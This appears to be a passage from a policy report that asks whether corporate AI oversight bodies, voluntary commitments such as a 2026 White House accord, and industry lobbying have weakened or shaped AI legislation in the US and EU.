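Three earlier bodies were weaker than the Trust or the Committee because they mainly gave advice. Google announced an eight-member external council on AI ethics in March 2019 and dissolved it nine days later, before it had done any work. More than 2,000 employees had objected to one member, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender rights and immigration. These employees were acting on principle rather than defending their shares.

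DeepMind Health, the medical arm of Google's AI laboratory in London, set up a panel of independent reviewers in 2016. The panel published annual reports that criticised the company on some points. In November 2018 Google announced that it would absorb the business into a new health division. The panel ended because the organisation it reviewed no longer existed in the same form, and nobody had to rebut its criticisms to end it.

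The AI ethics board at Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, had a better record. In 2019 the company followed the board's advice not to put face recognition on body cameras. In 2022 most of the board opposed a limited trial of Taser-equipped drones for police. Weeks later, after a mass shooting at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive announced a plan to develop such drones for schools. Nine members resigned, and Axon paused the project. The threat of embarrassment worked, but the board could use it only once and lost most of its members by using it. Anthropic's trustees could also resign in protest, but under the Trust's rules the remaining trustees would choose their replacements.

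### What a handful of cases can support

| Body | Who could remove it | Main pressure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben & Jerry's independent directors | Only the directors themselves, on paper | Owner and its investors | Owner worked around them in 2022; all had left by early 2026 |
| OpenAI's nonprofit board, 2023 | Only the directors themselves | Staff, Microsoft and other investors | Gave way in five days |
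| Google's advisory council | Google | Staff | Dissolved after nine days |
| DeepMind Health's panel | The company | Reorganisation | Ended with the old business |
| Axon's ethics board | Axon | Management's new product | Nine resigned; project paused |
| Anthropic's Trust | Stockholders; since the listing, founders with employees | Competitors | No public confrontation |

These cases show that legal independence from shareholders does not make a body safe from pressure. OpenAI's 2023 board had that independence and lost to people who held no votes. But there are too few cases to estimate how often such bodies fail. Fried and Reiter found two companies whose guardians investors could not remove, and both had a crisis. Even if such arrangements broke down only half the time, there would be a one-in-four chance that the first two both did.

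The absence of a crisis at Anthropic's Trust since 2023 is very weak evidence of its strength. The Ben & Jerry's arrangement lasted about 21 years before its public crisis, and OpenAI's combination of a nonprofit board and outside investors lasted a little over four. That is two breakdowns in some 25 years, or one every 12 or 13 years. If the Trust faced the same risk, it would have about a three in four chance of getting through its first three and a half years without a crisis. Fried told Gioino that other companies might copy Anthropic's structure if it works for 10 or 15 years.

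The list probably also overstates how often these bodies fail, because collapses make the news, while successful efforts to change management's mind usually stay private. Outsiders know about the Waterbury factory dispute because Ben & Jerry's directors described it in a lawsuit 14 years later, and they know about the delays Kolter's Committee requested because Elon Musk sued OpenAI.

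## Do embedded bodies weaken the demand for law?

Experiments on environmental policy have found that modest voluntary measures by companies can reduce people's support for strict laws. It is much less certain that trusts and safety committees at AI companies have this effect. Three states passed frontier AI laws while Anthropic's Trust and OpenAI's Committee existed, and Congress was already struggling to agree on a bill when six companies signed the White House Accord in September 2026.

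### Experiments on voters, activists and officials

Maxwell and colleagues had found that companies restrain themselves when they fear a law, but had not shown that this restraint weakens demand for one. Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz of Stanford University tested whether it does in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, which appeared in print in 2019. They ran experiments on voters, activists and government officials, all groups that press for environmental rules. Audubon, an American bird conservation group, helped them reach the activists.

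The researchers examined how each group responded to voluntary environmental programmes, in which companies agree to limit some harm although no law requires it. Relatively modest programmes dissuaded all three groups from seeking much stricter regulation. The effects were strongest when every company in an industry took part.

It matters that all three groups responded, because if voluntary programmes had reassured only voters, activists could still have campaigned and officials could still have written rules. Activists matter most, since they are the most likely to put time and money into a campaign.

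In an article for Stanford's business school (2019), Malhotra gave the example of the stock market circuit breaker, which halts trading when prices fall too fast and may keep governments from imposing a tax. Like OpenAI's Committee, a circuit breaker exists to stop something in an emergency, so it is a closer comparison than a cut in pollution.

### A study that found the opposite

Voluntary action can also increase support for a law. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* describes two studies which found that public support for requiring a practice can rise after companies announce that they have adopted it, although the effect depends on a person's political views. Such announcements might lead people to conclude that the private sector is dealing with the problem, or they might make people aware of the problem for the first time.

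The two results may be compatible. Malhotra and his colleagues compared modest voluntary programmes with much stricter regulation, while the later research looked at laws that would require what companies had just adopted voluntarily. A company's example could make people more willing to require the same practice everywhere but less willing to go beyond it. If AI followed this pattern, Anthropic's embedded evaluators would help a bill that makes such evaluators compulsory, but they might hurt a bill that creates a licensing agency. Displacement would then be hard to see, because a law would pass and the stricter bill would never reach a vote.

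### From pollution to AI

These experiments show that displacement is psychologically plausible, but not how large the effect would be for AI. A survey records what people think after reading about a programme, but a bill takes months or years to pass, and in that time critics can attack the programme and companies can make embarrassing mistakes. Any reassurance OpenAI's Committee offered in June 2026 had probably weakened by August, after the attack on Hugging Face.

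People might also find a safety committee less convincing than a pollution programme, because its results are harder to measure. But most people know far less about AI than about pollution, so they may rely more on a company's assurances. It is unclear which effect would be stronger. The finding about whole industries probably applies better to AI, because a trust at one AI company does not restrain its competitors.

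Researchers could test this directly by randomly dividing legislative staff into three groups. One would read about a safety committee at a single AI developer, another would read that all the leading developers had such committees, and the third would read about no committees. All three would say whether they supported a bill that required independent audits and another that let an agency block a release. If support for each bill were the same in every group, the case for displacement would be much weaker. If only the agency bill had less support among staff who read about committees, that would suggest that the committees make mild laws easier to pass and strict ones harder.

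### What six companies signed

The White House Accord is the closest real case to an industry-wide programme. President Trump signed the one-page document on 29 September 2026 with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes most of the text, which commits each company to four layers of checks:

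- internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment, and ensure that models do not hack into other systems;
- an internal team that makes sure these controls work and that the company fixes any problems;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work;
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the teams, receives reports from them and from the auditors, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

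The last layer resembles OpenAI's Committee but lacks the power to halt a release. Anthropic's Trust would not qualify, because the trustees are not directors, but the safety and risk committee of Anthropic's board might.

The Accord carries no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge of compliance, as National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out. It does not name the auditors or specify what they must test. Avani Desai (2026) warns in *The giant loophole in the White House AI deal* that two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of vastly different rigour, because the signatories did not define independence or say how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI assessments and would probably gain from stricter standards, but she is right about the gap. Displacement does the most harm when a weak measure looks strong, and a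 legislator who hears that all six companies have independent auditors cannot tell from that whether the audits are rigorous.

Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* notes that the Federal Trade Commission might be able to punish companies that break their commitments, because they made them publicly. The commission would first have to show that a company had broken a commitment, which is difficult when the commitment uses a term as vague as "robust".

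The signatories also said that, as the technology evolves, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws ...". They committed to the four layers whether or not a law required them.

The Accord does not cover the whole industry. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, among those who attended the meeting but did not sign. No Chinese developer signed either. The experimental evidence suggests that legislators who notice these gaps would find the Accord somewhat less reassuring than a complete agreement.

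By December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had taken the best-documented steps towards the four layers. The most important of these, OpenAI's Committee and both companies' promises to admit embedded evaluators, came before the Accord. Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI would be a better test of the Accord's effect, because a new safety committee or outside auditor at one of them would be easier to credit to the Accord.

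### The Senate talks

Senators had been discussing a much stronger measure than the Accord. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) described a draft in mid-September that would let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The secretary could also send government auditors to test their products. John Thune, the Republican majority leader, was negotiating with Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the commerce committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Under the Accord, companies choose their own auditors and nobody can demand proof.

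The Senate talks were in trouble before the companies signed the Accord on 29 September. Early that day, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bipartisan bill before the November election.

A narrower bill had failed on the Senate floor 13 days earlier. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, wanted to require developers of advanced models to build in an emergency off switch that the companies would control. He asked for unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block, and Rand Paul of Kentucky objected. According to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Paul argued that Congress should understand the technology better before imposing broad requirements, and that an open-ended rule might reach search engines and medical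 software. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks, which Kennedy rejected, saying it would cause delay. In this account, Paul did not argue that companies were already policing themselves, and he could not have cited the Accord because nobody had signed it yet.

So the signed Accord caused neither setback. Senators may have heard that the White House was preparing an agreement, but they had a simpler reason to be discouraged. On 14 September Trump said existing powers were adequate to regulate and prosecute technology companies, which Reuters took as a sign that he would not sign a bill setting new rules. Trump's opposition may explain both the stalled talks and the Accord. That would fit Lyon's observation that American officials tend to create voluntary programmes when political resistance rules out anything stronger.

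The administration presented voluntary action as an alternative to regulation. According to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Trump called the approach "self-policing", as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." These remarks show how the government wanted people to see the Accord, but not that any senator changed position because of it.

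Outside regulation lost less than it might seem when the Senate talks stalled. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft would also have overridden some state AI laws. Without it, California, New York and Illinois can enforce their own laws. Whether the public would have been better off with the federal bill depends on how willing a commerce secretary would have been to use the new powers.

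Congress had not made the four layers compulsory by late November. Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* describes several bipartisan proposals that would require independent audits, incident reports and evaluations before release, none of which had become law. On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials, which is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities by early February 2027. If it recommends a law based on the Accord, that would be good evidence that voluntary commitments can lead to binding ones.

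### Laws that passed anyway

State legislators still voted to regulate AI companies after some had set up internal oversight bodies. The Illinois Senate passed SB 315 by 52 votes to 5 in May 2026, and the House then passed it unanimously. By then the Trust was almost three years old, and the Committee had been able to halt OpenAI's releases since October 2025. State lawmakers said they were going ahead because the federal government had not acted, according to Shaw Local's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026). Connecticut has also passed a narrower law on internal risk reporting and whistleblower protection.

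Even the opposition in Illinois had little to do with internal governance. Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of startups and small AI companies, called the bill's compulsory audits an "expensive requirement" for firms with few or no lawyers. His complaint was about cost, and it was an odd one because the bill applied only to developers with revenues above $500 million. OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies with well-known oversight bodies, testified for the bill.

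Embedded bodies did not prevent these laws, but they may have affected their content. Industry lobbyists had urged state lawmakers to create what amounted to a national standard. Jon Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, told Capitol News Illinois that many of the requirements were still modest for a technology of this scale and should be a foundation rather than an upper limit.

The laws also cover few models. All three apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the threshold for the strictest duties under European law. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed the American threshold now, although analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The high threshold doesn't necessarily reflect any company's influence, since legislators had good reason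 to exempt small developers.

New York's RAISE Act is a clearer case of a bill that was weakened. The legislature passed it in June 2025 with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that cut those figures to $1 million and $3 million and brought the law closer to California's. The public argument for the changes was about matching California, and it could be made without mentioning a trust or safety committee. Critics of the technology industry can still fairly call the changes a victory for its lobbyists.

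### What the companies lobbied for

A company can oppose a bill, try to change it, or argue that its own governance makes the bill unnecessary. The first two are ordinary lobbying, which companies without an oversight body also do. Only the third would directly link embedded bodies to weaker law.

| Date | Company | What it did | Kind of influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | OpenAI | Opposed an amendment to the EU AI Act that might have put its general-purpose systems in the high-risk category, and described its existing safeguards | Shaping, partly by citing its own practices |
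| August 2024 | OpenAI | Opposed California's SB 1047, which covered catastrophic risks from the largest models, and said such rules should be federal | Opposing |
| August 2024 | Anthropic | Told the governor that the amended SB 1047's benefits probably outweighed its costs, after asking for changes | Shaping, then cautious support |
| March 2025 | OpenAI | Proposed that companies in a voluntary federal partnership get relief from state AI bills | Offering a voluntary arrangement in place of law |
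| June 2025 | Anthropic | Publicly opposed a ten-year federal ban on state AI laws | Opposing preemption |
| August 2025 | OpenAI | Asked California to treat developers as compliant if they had signed the EU code or a safety agreement with a federal agency | Shaping |
| September 2025 | Anthropic | Endorsed California's SB 53 | Supporting |
| May 2026 | Both | Testified for Illinois's SB 315 | Supporting |
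| September 2026 | OpenAI | Called for mandatory national safety rules | Supporting |

Anthropic has supported binding rules more consistently than OpenAI, which opposed a state bill in 2024 but endorsed one in 2026. Mondaq quotes OpenAI as calling the 2026 measure "one of the strongest frontier AI safety laws in the country". OpenAI has favoured a single national standard throughout. That preference could lead to stronger law if Congress passes a demanding statute, or to weaker law if Congress overrides state laws and puts little in their place.

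AI companies and their executives have funded political groups on opposing sides of the debate over regulation. Leading the Future, which campaigns for light regulation and against a patchwork of state laws, started in August 2025 with commitments of more than $100 million. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is one of its main backers, though he gave his own money, not the company's. The group campaigned against Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, which supports AI safeguards and opposes overriding state laws unless Congress passes strong federal ones. Meta has also financed its own political groups.

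Brockman also signed the Accord for OpenAI, so the same person has promised a board committee on safety and helped to pay for a campaign against a legislator who wanted safety rules. The promise may have been sincere, but his example shows why legislators should not assume that a company with good internal governance, or its leadership, will welcome outside regulation.

### Arguments from a company's own governance

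The best documented case of a frontier developer using its own conduct to argue against a stricter rule is OpenAI's 2022 paper for EU officials, which Time published the following year. OpenAI argued that its general-purpose systems were not inherently high-risk and described its measures to prevent misuse. A policy analyst at the digital rights group Access Now told Time that the company was in effect asking officials to trust it to regulate itself. The final AI Act did not treat all general-purpose systems as high-risk, but many other companies and some governments had also wanted that outcome.

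OpenAI came close to the same argument in its 2025 proposals. It asked governments to accept voluntary agreements in place of compliance with state rules, though it did not claim that it was already safe enough. In both years it relied on safety practices and agreements rather than on a trust or board committee.

Companies can also cite their own practices in favour of a law. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said the bill would make official what it and other leading developers already did, and would stop competitors from cutting back on disclosure as their models grew more powerful. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* would lead one to expect this kind of support for a law that requires what the company already does.

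The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, has come closest to using an embedded body as a reason for less law. It argues that the Accord, including its board committees, might give the government enough power over bad actors to quell some of the concerns behind calls for more AI regulation, and that some bills in Congress take a similar approach. A critic would object to this similarity because the Accord borrows the popular parts of those bills and leaves out the penalties. But Cato generally opposes new regulation and would probably have opposed these bills without the Accord. Its argument matters more if it gives undecided legislators a respectable reason to wait.

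### Meta's Oversight Board

Social media offers a precedent in which legislation has already passed. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg proposed an independent body to review Facebook's decisions about which posts to remove. That body, the Oversight Board, began accepting cases in October 2020 with $130 million in a trust that the company could not simply take back. Its rulings on individual posts bind the company, now called Meta, but its advice on general policy does not.

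The European Commission proposed the Digital Services Act that December, about two months after the Board opened. Since August 2023, the Act has required the largest platforms to assess the risks their services create, pay for independent audits every year and give users ways to challenge decisions about their posts. The Commission can fine a platform up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover. European officials knew about the Board and legislated anyway, as the experiments would suggest, since the Board covered one company and the law was meant for all the platforms.

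Meta did not present the Board as a complete substitute for law. After the company suspended Trump's accounts in January 2021, Nick Clegg, then its head of global affairs, said that elected lawmakers should set the framework for such decisions but that the company had to decide in the meantime. Amodei makes a similar argument for acting before governments do.

Meta's Oversight Board kept operating after the EU's Digital Services Act took effect, and it now has a role alongside the law. The Act lets national regulators certify independent bodies to settle disputes between users and platforms, and the Board's trust provided $15 million to start one in Ireland, Appeals Centre Europe. The centre handles complaints about Meta and other companies. This is one of the better examples of private oversight complementing regulation, because the expertise people had built up at one company became useful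 under a public system.

The Board has done less well as a check on Meta's general direction. In January 2025 Meta ended its American fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on hateful speech. Three months later the Board complained that Meta had announced the changes hastily and outside its regular procedure. The Board could overturn decisions about particular posts but could not stop Meta from rewriting the rules. The EU, by contrast, can require Meta to assess the risks of a major change before making it in Europe.

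The comparison with AI is limited because European legislators could judge the Board's value far more easily than anyone can judge that of OpenAI's Committee. The Board publishes its decisions, and users can see when a post is removed or restored.

### Laws that might have been

None of these cases shows what legislators would have done without the bodies. Researchers cannot compare places with and without embedded bodies, because the same few companies operate everywhere. Illinois passed a law and Congress did not, although the same Trust and Committee existed for both. Party control, lobbying and the president's position explain the difference more easily.

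The timing of new oversight bodies and new laws can also mislead. If the threat of regulation prompts companies to create these bodies, the two may appear together even if the bodies weaken the laws. *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, which models how self-regulation and public rules interact, shows that the possibility of self-regulation can save administrative costs but delay action. Delay is especially hard to detect because a law passed two years late looks the same on paper as one that was never going to pass sooner.

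Even a large effect could be hard to detect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Congress had a 30 per cent chance of passing a frontier AI law by the end of 2027 without the Accord and a 20 per cent chance with it. The Accord would have cut the law's chances by a third, but Congress would probably not pass the law either way. Someone who initially thought the Accord was equally likely to have this effect or none should be only about 53 per cent sure of the effect if Congress failed to pass the law, and still 40 per cent sure if Congress passed it.

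Drafts and correspondence would reveal more than the outcome. If a senator's staff dropped a clause after a briefing on a company's safety committee, their emails might show it. But Congress has exempted itself from the US Freedom of Information Act, so researchers can't use that law to obtain them.
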